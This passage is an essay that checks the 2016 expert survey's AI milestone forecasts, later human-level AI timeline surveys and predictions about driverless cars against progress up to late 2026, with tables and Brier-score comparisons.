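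Respondents to the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2051. Those who answered in percentages gave it a 5% chance by 2026. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the start-up's program AxiomProver received the 2025 problems as each half of the exam began. It solved eight before the exam ended and the other four in the following days. It wrote its solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The first problem took it 110 minutes, and the proof ran to 652 lines, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

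Eight problems are worth 80 points, so AxiomProver would not have beaten the top student under exam conditions. But the milestone has no time limit, and twelve correct solutions are worth 120 points. Another team has since solved all twelve with general-purpose models from the big labs, so a model specially trained for proofs was not necessary. The forecast placed the milestone about 25 years too late.

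The survey's hardest mathematical task was to prove, "routinely and autonomously", theorems good enough for the leading mathematics journals of 2016. The AI also had to choose which theorems to prove. The median forecast date was 2066, and the forecast chance of success within ten years was again 5%.

For comparison, the author of the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about a 20% chance in January 2026 of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The best models of 2025 had earned gold-medal scores but failed the hardest problem. The blogger judged that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", but several readers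 disagreed because they doubted that AI could explain its work well enough to write the paper alone.

That objection matters less for the 2016 milestone, which requires theorems, not papers. AI has proved more open problems since August, including better-known ones, so "routinely" is becoming hard to dispute. The remaining doubt is about the choice of theorems, since people had posed most of these problems. It is therefore doubtful that AI has met the milestone on a strict reading, though the mathematics is good enough and the forecast of 2066 was far too late either way.

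### Robots and games after 2023

One robot forecast was almost exactly right. The median forecast for when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets was 2026. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating the course on its own. The human record was about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

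At its average pace, the robot would run five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, which would beat any person, since nobody has run the distance in less than 12 and a half. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that other humanoids beat the human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres in August, although they ran under their own rules. Progress was sudden. The winning robot in the 2025 half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes, so someone grading the forecast that year could reasonably have called it hopeless.

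Robots have done much worse at tasks that involve handling objects than at running. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" by late 2021. Several companies have since filmed robots folding clothes, but the robots worked more slowly than people. The Lego task required a robot with ordinary hardware to build any set from its instructions. Robots have assembled small brick models in demonstrations, but this falls far short of the task.

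Researchers gave machines a 90% chance of mastering Angry Birds, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers, within ten years. This was the highest chance for any of the 32 tasks. Both graders found in 2023 that the best human players were still better than machines. Levermore thought this was mainly because the labs hadn't seriously tried. He guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two of four neglected tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, Go with few practice games, and Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

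The missed forecast for Go is easier to excuse, because the task requires a program to learn far more from each game than strong Go programs have. It must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, which was about 50,000 for Lee Sedol by the survey's estimate. Strong Go programs have trained on millions. Even AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to none, had trained on about 4.9 million games against itself, nearly a hundred times Lee's total.

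AI has become better at games that nobody trained it to play. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps, and that the newer Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software written for the game. The 2016 task was to play a random computer game at a beginner's level after less than ten minutes of practice. These results make that plausible for slow, turn-based games but provide little evidence about fast ones.

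### Language, speech and music after 2023

The 2023 disputes over translation and essays are now mostly moot. Chatbots translate between all the widely spoken languages, and the standard was fairly low: an untrained bilingual person. Even in 2023, one of Levermore's readers said that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he did, though it struggled with idioms. Chatbots can also write a history essay that would earn a high grade. Some of these essays would fail the AI-writing detectors that schools now use, but in 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied text.

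The transcription task required a machine to transcribe speech with "a variety of accents in a noisy environment." Both graders counted OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, as a success. Alexander had first planned to reject it because professional transcribers were still better, but the task only required matching a typical person.

Reading aloud is less certain, because the AI's voice must be good enough that an expert listener can't tell it from a human's. In a 2025 experiment, ordinary listeners judged cloned voices to be real about as often as they judged real voices to be real. Phone banking is also doubtful. The AI must do as well as human operators without annoying customers more, and in 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after its voice bot failed to reduce staff workload.

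A song also had to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40". An AI-generated country song topped a US download chart in November 2025, but a few thousand sales can be enough for that. The main chart is much harder to climb, and a song's position on it depends on promotion and fame as well as quality. Until an AI-generated song reaches the Top 40, people can disagree about whether one is good enough to do so.

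### All 32 tasks

"Met" in this table means public evidence satisfies the plain wording. "Doubtful" means the evidence comes close, or reasonable graders could disagree. "Not shown" means no public result comes close enough, although a leading lab might manage the task if it tried. The verdict compares the result with the median date, and "on time" means within a year of that date.

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Evidence | Status | Verdict |
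|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 50% | Both graders accept 2022 | Met | On time |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 50% | Both graders accept 2022 | Met | Early |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 40% | Both graders accept 2022 | Met | Early |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | 25% | Chatbots, from 2023 | Met | On time |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 50% | Chatbots; graders unsure in 2023 | Met | On time or late |
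| Transcribe accented, noisy speech | 2026 | 65% | Whisper, 2022 | Met | Early |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 50% | Cloned voices fool ordinary listeners | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Handle phone banking | 2022 | 40% | Banks use voice bots, with mixed results | Doubtful | Late at best |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | 30% | Whisper learned from web audio with matching text, a similar task | Doubtful | Unclear |
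| Translate a newly found language from one document | 2036 | 20% | In 2024 Google's Gemini learned some Kalamang from a grammar, a word list and example sentences | Not shown | Not due |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 1% | No known case | Not shown | Not due |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | All 12 problems solved, December 2025 | Met | 25 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Open problems solved in 2026; people posed most of them | Doubtful | Early if met |
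| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 50% | Both graders accept 2021 | Met | Early |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 50% | Fast learned sorter, but people designed its method | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 20% | Programs find equations in data; the task includes doing the experiments | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Group images into new classes | Late 2020 | 50% | Both graders accept 2021 | Met | On time |
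| Recognise an object seen once | 2024 | 25% | Image models are much better, but human-level results in all settings are unproven | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 50% | Both graders accept 2021 | Met | Early |
| Compose a top-40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Number one on a minor US chart, 2025 | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Imitate a particular artist | 2026 | 60% | Fake Drake song spread widely in 2023, but a person wrote it | Doubtful | Unclear |
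| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Pluribus beat top professionals, 2019 | Met | On time |
| Explain moves in any game | 2026 | 30% | Both graders accept 2022 | Met | Early |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video | 2021 | 70% | AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players, without video | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | DeepMind's Agent57 did so on the usual set of 57 games, 2020 | Doubtful | Early if met |
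| Play a random game after ten minutes | 2026 | 25% | AI finishes *Pokémon*; fast games uncertain | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 40% | EfficientZero did well after two hours, 2021 | Not shown | Overdue |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | People still ahead in 2023; few serious attempts | Not shown | Overdue |
| Beat the best Go players with few training games | Late 2024 | 10% | Strong programs train on millions of games | Not shown | Overdue |
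| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | Half-marathon at faster than record 5 km pace, April 2026 | Met | On time |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Late 2021 | 55% | Robots fold clothes, but slowly | Not shown | Overdue |
| Build any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | Robots build small models | Not shown | Overdue |

Machines have clearly met 13 of the 32 milestones. Another 12 are doubtful, so the total is between 13 and 25. Of the 28 milestones whose median predicted dates have passed, machines have met between 12 and 23.

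The researchers' ten-year percentages add up to 12.9 tasks. The respondents who answered in years implied about 18, if Levermore's rounding is applied at the ten-year mark. Both totals fit the range of 13 to 25, the first only after rounding. The survey did well as a forecast of how much AI would improve in ten years, although many other forecasts would also fit such a wide range.

The forecasts look worse when measured by Brier score, which needs no rounding this time because some respondents gave a chance for exactly ten years. Those respondents score 0.26 if every doubtful task counts as unmet and 0.35 if every one counts as met. The most favourable mixture of verdicts gives 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The respondents who answered in years score worse than 0.25 in both cases, with 0.33 if the doubtful tasks are all unmet and 0.28 if they are all met.

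This doesn't mean the researchers became worse forecasters after 2023. At 5.5 years, most of their probabilities were still low and most tasks were still undone, and a 10% forecast for something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of only 0.01. Their ten-year probabilities were higher, and by then more of the tasks they thought unlikely had been done.

### Two large errors

Two forecasts account for about a fifth of the total penalty on the strict count. The Putnam had a 5% chance and happened, which costs

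$$(0.05-1)^2 = 0.9025$$

Angry Birds had a 90% chance and, on the public evidence, did not happen:

$$(0.90-0)^2 = 0.81$$

Together they cost 1.71. Answering 50% to both would have cost 0.50.

A single miss at 90% proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one in ten such forecasts. And if some lab could have won at Angry Birds within a year, the forecast was right even though nobody has demonstrated it. The mathematical error is more serious. Researchers gave the Putnam and the journal theorems a 5% chance each. If those chances had been accurate and independent, both events would happen only once in 400 times. They aren't independent, because a system that can do one is well on its way to doing the other, so it is fairer to count them as a single mistake of thinking that machines were decades away from being good at mathematics.

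The two errors also make the researchers' ranking of the tasks less accurate. On average, the researchers gave a 43% chance to the tasks that AI has clearly done and 39% to those that nobody has shown it doing. Without the Putnam and Angry Birds, the averages are 47% and 31%, so the researchers did know something about which tasks were easier.

### Which kinds of task came early

Adding up the ten-year chances for each type of task shows where the forecasts went wrong.

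| Type | Tasks | Expected by 2026 | Clearly met | Met if doubtful tasks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 11 | 4.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Images and music | 5 | 2.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Games | 8 | 3.9 | 2 | 5 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

AI beat expectations in language and mathematics even on the strict count. In games, it may have done better or worse than expected. It fell slightly short in robotics, but that total means little because it covers only three tasks, and the individual laundry and Lego forecasts are more informative. Levermore found much the same pattern in 2023, with text and code ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind.

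These successes are not separate tests of the researchers' judgement. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT alone with five new milestones. Respondents had treated question-answering, essays and explanations as different problems, but one kind of model did all of them within a few months. Anyone who had foreseen that model would have changed their forecasts for all of these tasks.

The respondents seem to have judged difficulty partly by what people find hard, and people find the Putnam much harder than playing Angry Birds or folding shirts. But an AI system can learn from a great deal of written mathematics, and because a computer can check formal proofs, the system can practise on millions of problems and find out at once whether it succeeded. A robot that folds shirts has far less recorded experience to learn from, and each attempt takes time because it has to handle a physical shirt. Games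 also offer quick, automatic feedback, which suggests that slow progress on them has more to do with labs losing interest after AlphaStar.

### Whole occupations

The survey also asked when machines could do entire jobs "better and more cheaply than human workers". The people who answered in years gave median dates of late 2029 for retail salespeople, 2046 for surgeons and 2066 for AI researchers. (The often-quoted dates of 2031 for retail and 2053 for surgeons combine the answers to both versions of the question. The 2026 date for truck drivers belongs with the forecasts about driverless vehicles.) None of the three median dates has arrived, but the ten-year forecasts can now be checked. Respondents gave a 30% chance for retail salespeople, 5% for surgeons and 0% for AI researchers. Machines can't yet do all the work of any of these occupations, so all three forecasts were on the right side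 of 50%. Respondents also gave a 1% chance that AI researchers' work would be fully automatable by 2036. But the same group's 5% forecast for the Putnam was wrong, since machines succeeded months before the ten years were up.

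## How do the forecasts of human-level AI look now?

Most of the 2016 survey's dates for single tasks have passed, but the dates forecast for human-level AI were much later. Between 2014 and 2018, most experts put the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2068, so it is too early to say whether they were right. AI has since come close to some definitions of "human-level" and is still far from others, so how a forecast looks now depends heavily on which definition the forecaster used.

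### The expert surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the poll that later researchers compared their surveys with. They published a short version in 2014. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) existed, meaning a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 who replied, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The 72 respondents from conferences on general AI made the overall median earlier, since the medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to say what "most" meant, because it could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions in which most people work.

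The 2016 survey set a higher bar. It defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues put the 10% date in 2025 and the even-chance date in 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with North American degrees expected it in 74. (A nearly equivalent question about every occupation produced a date 77 years later than the one about every task.)

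Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, suspected that enthusiasts for general AI had skewed Müller and Bostrom's poll. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he used their easier definition but surveyed 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker program. The median forecast was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. Walsh suggested that public expectations might need dampening.

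Grace and colleagues took the close match with Walsh's experts as a sign that their result was robust. But they also described their definition as more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, and said that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. Walsh's experts gave the same year for AI doing most jobs as well as a typical person as Grace's experts gave for AI doing every task better and more cheaply. Perhaps other differences between the groups offset the effect of the definitions. It seems more likely that many respondents had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the wording.

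Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked about superintelligence instead, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows of the main American AI association answered in March 2016. None chose "in the next 10 years", six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose "never".

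Etzioni argued that these answers refuted Bostrom's data. But the option "more than 25 years" began in 2041, and the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median of 2050 even for HLMI, so someone who agreed with them would have chosen the same option. People who chose it could also still be concerned about AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell chose it and then co-wrote a reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

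*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey, completed by 164 people at three conferences in the summer of 2018, on what share of the tasks that people are paid to do AI could feasibly perform. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. The same respondents gave only an even chance that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028, which doesn't fit well with their median estimate of 60% for that year.

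| Survey | When | Target | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | Not given |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2017 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2017 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
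| Walsh, news readers | 2017 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, by any mix of systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, by one broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

### Kurzweil and Karnofsky

The best-known individual forecast is Ray Kurzweil's. In *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, an interview with Thompson (2017), he repeated his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which he had first made in 1999. His test was a valid Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge converses with it and can't tell it from a person. He thought no simple language trick could pass it, so a machine that passed would have the full range of human intelligence.

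Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was more cautious about the date and more careful about the definition. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by May 2036, meaning AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost. It could also qualify by doing everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a change.

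### What can already be scored

The forecasts gave dates by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10% chance of arriving, and only a few of those dates have passed. HLMI did not arrive by 2022 or 2025, which is unsurprising given a 10% chance. We could learn little about calibration from these forecasts even if all their dates had passed, because they concern much the same event.

Etzioni's poll has the clearest result so far. All 80 fellows ruled out superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. The 54 who said "more than 25 years" will be wrong if superintelligence arrives before March 2041, and the 20 who said "never" will be wrong if it arrives at all.

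The 2023 date has passed for the forecast that AI could do 40% of paid tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks to count. No single outcome can refute Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, because it allows for transformative AI either arriving by then or not. He used the estimate to help justify spending on AI risks, and a lower limit was enough for that purpose.

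The 2016 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, so its arrival in 2045 would count only slightly against their forecasts. Arrival in 2028 would count heavily against them, because the respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2025 and presumably not much more by 2028.

### How the dates moved

For several years after 2016, researchers' forecasts hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 296 researchers, conducted mostly in late 2019. As a group, they gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a somewhat easier target than the one in the 2016 survey. The researchers running the survey also put the original question to 49 people from the 2016 survey. Their even-chance date moved from 2062 to 2076,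 but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

The 2022 repeat of the survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its median forecast for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 median. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the median was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

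The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. The question's wording made more difference. People asked to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the shift since 2022, but wording can't explain the shift, because even the longer estimate is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

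Not all of the more recent forecasts continue the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. It defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

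Those dates apply only if the event happens. Combining the experts' two medians gives a rough overall chance by 2050 of

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The panel put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. That is only a few years earlier than the date from the 2016 survey, even though the panel's target leaves out physical work. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and the question requires them to agree, which may take time after the technology exists. Still, the result is a reason not to extrapolate a straight line from 2060 and 2047.

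Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner than this panel does. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They use the term, roughly, for AI researchers that a company would rather keep than the best human team without AI. Before the update, the one with the earliest forecast had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Croxton reports that some experts think superintelligence itself could come in 2027 (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

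The move towards earlier dates suggests that the medians of 2016 and 2017 were too late, because the later forecasters had seen more evidence. But it doesn't prove it. Suppose a careful forecaster in 2016 gave some probability to HLMI by 2050. By the rules of probability, that number should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold in 2023, weighted by how likely each was:

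$$P_{2016} = E\left[P_{2023}\right]$$

Good news about AI should therefore raise the probability, and the rise doesn't show that the first estimate was unreasonable. The 2023 respondents might also have overreacted, since they answered after a year of constant publicity for chatbots.

The timing of the shift is harder to excuse, because the 2022 median was almost identical to the 2016 one even though GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers seem to have given little weight to language models until they were widely used. There is some evidence that forecasters still underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. If that pattern holds, the 2026 panel's dates are too late as well, although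 18 months of progress is weak evidence about a date in 2050.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has advanced fastest in work on computers. The evaluator METR measures how long a software task, in human expert time, a model can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected between three and four hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the panel's survey was still open, METR reported a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

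The panel also forecast when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Those dates look late, given that the best figure had doubled before the survey closed. But a model that succeeds at well-specified software tasks may still be unable to do a whole job.

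AI has also become better at handling unfamiliar situations, including games that nobody trained it to play. A critic in 2016 could have cited this ability as something narrow AI would never have.

Even so, models have continued to fail at things that people find easy, such as the clock-reading in the 2026 AI Index.

Even a small error rate matters when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake with probability

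$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Agents that check their work do better, and people make mistakes too. But an employer needs to know how often a worker fails at ordinary tasks, and a high score on hard mathematics provides little information about that.

Physical work is much further behind. Robots outran the best human runners in 2026, but no machine could yet clean a house or fold laundry as fast as a shop worker. Forecasters had expected some of this delay. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 respondents thought it would take another 17 years for machines to have an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house.

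### Which definitions AI has nearly met

Kurzweil's definition is the closest to being met. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona. They judged the model to be the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil would want a stricter test, though he did not specify its length or rules in the interview. If AI passes one by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but he may still have been wrong about what it shows, since a machine can apparently talk like a person without having the full range of human abilities.

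The other definitions need more than conversation:

| Definition | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Valid Turing test (Kurzweil) | Nearly met; short versions passed |
| Half of paid tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Possible for many office tasks; nobody has counted |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Not met, but fast progress |
| Nearly all non-physical work, with a cost limit (Forecasting Research Institute) | Not met; success varies greatly between tasks |
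| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | AI contributes to research; no change yet on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Most professions, at a typical human's level (Müller and Bostrom; Walsh) | Not met; depends on how one counts physical jobs |
| Smarter than the best people in practically every field (Etzioni) | Met in parts of mathematics, not across most fields |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (Grace and colleagues) | Far off, mainly because of physical work |

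The old ambiguity about whether "most professions" means most occupations or most workers' jobs now matters a great deal. AI could match typical workers in more than half of the occupations on a list and still be unable to do the jobs of most of the world's workers. Such a list contains many kinds of analyst, clerk and engineer, while builders, farm workers, cooks, cleaners and carers make up a far larger share of the workforce than of the list.

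### Have the long forecasts failed?

There is a good case that the forecasts of human-level AI have failed in substance. Walsh's 2017 paper names manipulation, common-sense reasoning and natural language understanding as fundamental areas in which AI and robotics still struggled. AI is now good at understanding language, and its common-sense reasoning has improved enormously, at least in text. Only manipulation still looks like the obstacle it was. AI has also done mathematics that the 2016 respondents did not expect until the 2050s and 2060s. A forecaster who arrived at 2061 by expecting decades of work on problems that took less than ten years misunderstood how AI would develop, even if the date turns out to be right.

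Before 2016, experts also had a poor idea of which approaches would lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by artificial neural networks with 40% and large datasets with 36%. Karnofsky worried that people answered surveys without much thought and might be extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the money and researchers entering the field. He thought survey errors could run in either direction, but that this one would make the forecast dates too late.

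On the other hand, the 2016 survey asked about every task, and this makes the slowest task decisive. If machines master task $i$ in year $T_i$, then

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

Progress on programming, translation and mathematics does not bring forward the date of human-level AI if machines still can't do electrical wiring or nursing until 2060. The machines must also be cheaper than people, and a robot that can wire a house may cost more than an electrician for years. A forecast from 2016 that gave a late date because of robotics and costs has not yet been proved wrong.

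These two arguments mostly concern different things, but they overlap on whether AI will speed up the research that robots need. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the same thing happens in robotics, physical work could catch up quickly, and the long forecasts would be wrong even with physical work included. But robotics research also depends on building machines and testing them in real kitchens and hospitals, which better software can speed up only so much. Evidence from software companies can't show which effect is stronger.

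A fair test would use a random sample of paid tasks, including physical work, weighted by the number of people who do them. AI systems and ordinary workers would do each task several times, and judges would grade the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Costs would include supervision and correcting mistakes. AI would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition if it matched typical workers in the jobs that employ most people, and it would meet the 2016 definition only if it did every task better than workers and cost less. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on a panel's agreement, which is easier to arrange but measures opinion. Without a task-based test, people could still disagree in 2061 about whether HLMI has arrived.

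## Did driverless vehicles arrive when they were expected?

Human-level AI still looks distant mainly because of physical work, and driving is a physical job that many forecasters of 2014–2018 expected machines to take over soon. Ministers and company leaders gave firm dates for driverless cars, mostly between 2017 and 2021, but these were too early, often by five years or more. People in fifteen US cities can now pay for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

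"Driverless" here means the vehicle needs no person on board to watch the road or take over. Systems that need constant supervision, such as the one Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving, don't count. Engineers call a car "level 4" if it can drive itself within a chosen area or in suitable weather, and "level 5" if it can drive itself wherever a person could drive. Every driverless taxi in service today is level 4.

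### The dates

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast, aim or promise | Due | Position when due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Taxis in some American and Chinese cities |
| Anthony Foxx | 2016 | Driverless cars operating across the US | 2021 | One public taxi service, near Phoenix |
| World Economic Forum survey | 2015 | 10% of cars on US roads driverless | 2025–26 | Far below 0.1% |
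| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Driver assistance only |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | 2017 | No such drive |
| Ford | 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels, in high volume | 2021 | None |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Launch postponed |
| UK government | 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on British roads | 2021 | None in public use |
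| Waymo, formerly Google's car project | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Hundreds of cars |

The British government was setting a target when it said in its November 2017 budget that it "wants to see" driverless cars by 2021. Parliament didn't pass the law to permit them until 2024. The companies' dates were partly forecasts and partly meant to attract investors, and a company that admitted it needed ten years might have had trouble raising money.

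Foxx's two forecasts are the easiest to compare, because he shortened his timeline from ten years to five within a year. Driverless taxis were not "across the country" by 2021, as the five-year forecast required, though that is a fair description in 2026. The ten-year forecast, made in 2015, is too vague for a firm verdict but came much closer. By the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis were running in several American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu was reporting 250,000 driverless rides in its best week.

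The World Economic Forum surveyed 816 executives and experts, mostly from the technology industry, and about 79% expected driverless cars to reach 10% of the US total by 2025. The average expected date was 2026. The US has about 285 million registered vehicles, so 10% would be 28.5 million. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo, the largest American operator, had roughly 4,000 in October 2026, or 0.0014% of the total. Even if rivals had 100,000 more, the share would be under 0.04%. This was the largest miss in the table, and the forecast came from a large panel rather than one optimistic chief executive.

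Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, made both a poor forecast and a good one. In 2015 he said his team was committed to making sure that his eldest son, who could get a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. A year later he said the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and began to reach large numbers of people elsewhere only in 2024.

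### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, and by October it operated in 15 US cities, as Hong reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). (Other counts give 13 areas, because some treat neighbouring cities as one.)

California's regulator publishes more detail than Waymo does, and Hubbard (2026) reports the regulator's third-quarter figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day, which was 50% more than a year earlier. But September's weekly rate was only about 8% above the previous peak in April.

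Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars needed help from Waymo's remote staff 161,824 times, about once every 206 miles. A car that sometimes needs remote help is still driverless by the definition above, but its operator has not eliminated human labour.

Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number of Jaguars it announced in 2018. If it succeeds, it will reach that fleet size about five years late.

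Tesla's promises look worse. It began carrying taxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and removed the employee from some cars in January 2026. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 and wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors ran driverless taxis in San Francisco through its subsidiary Cruise, but stopped funding them in December 2024.

### Rare situations

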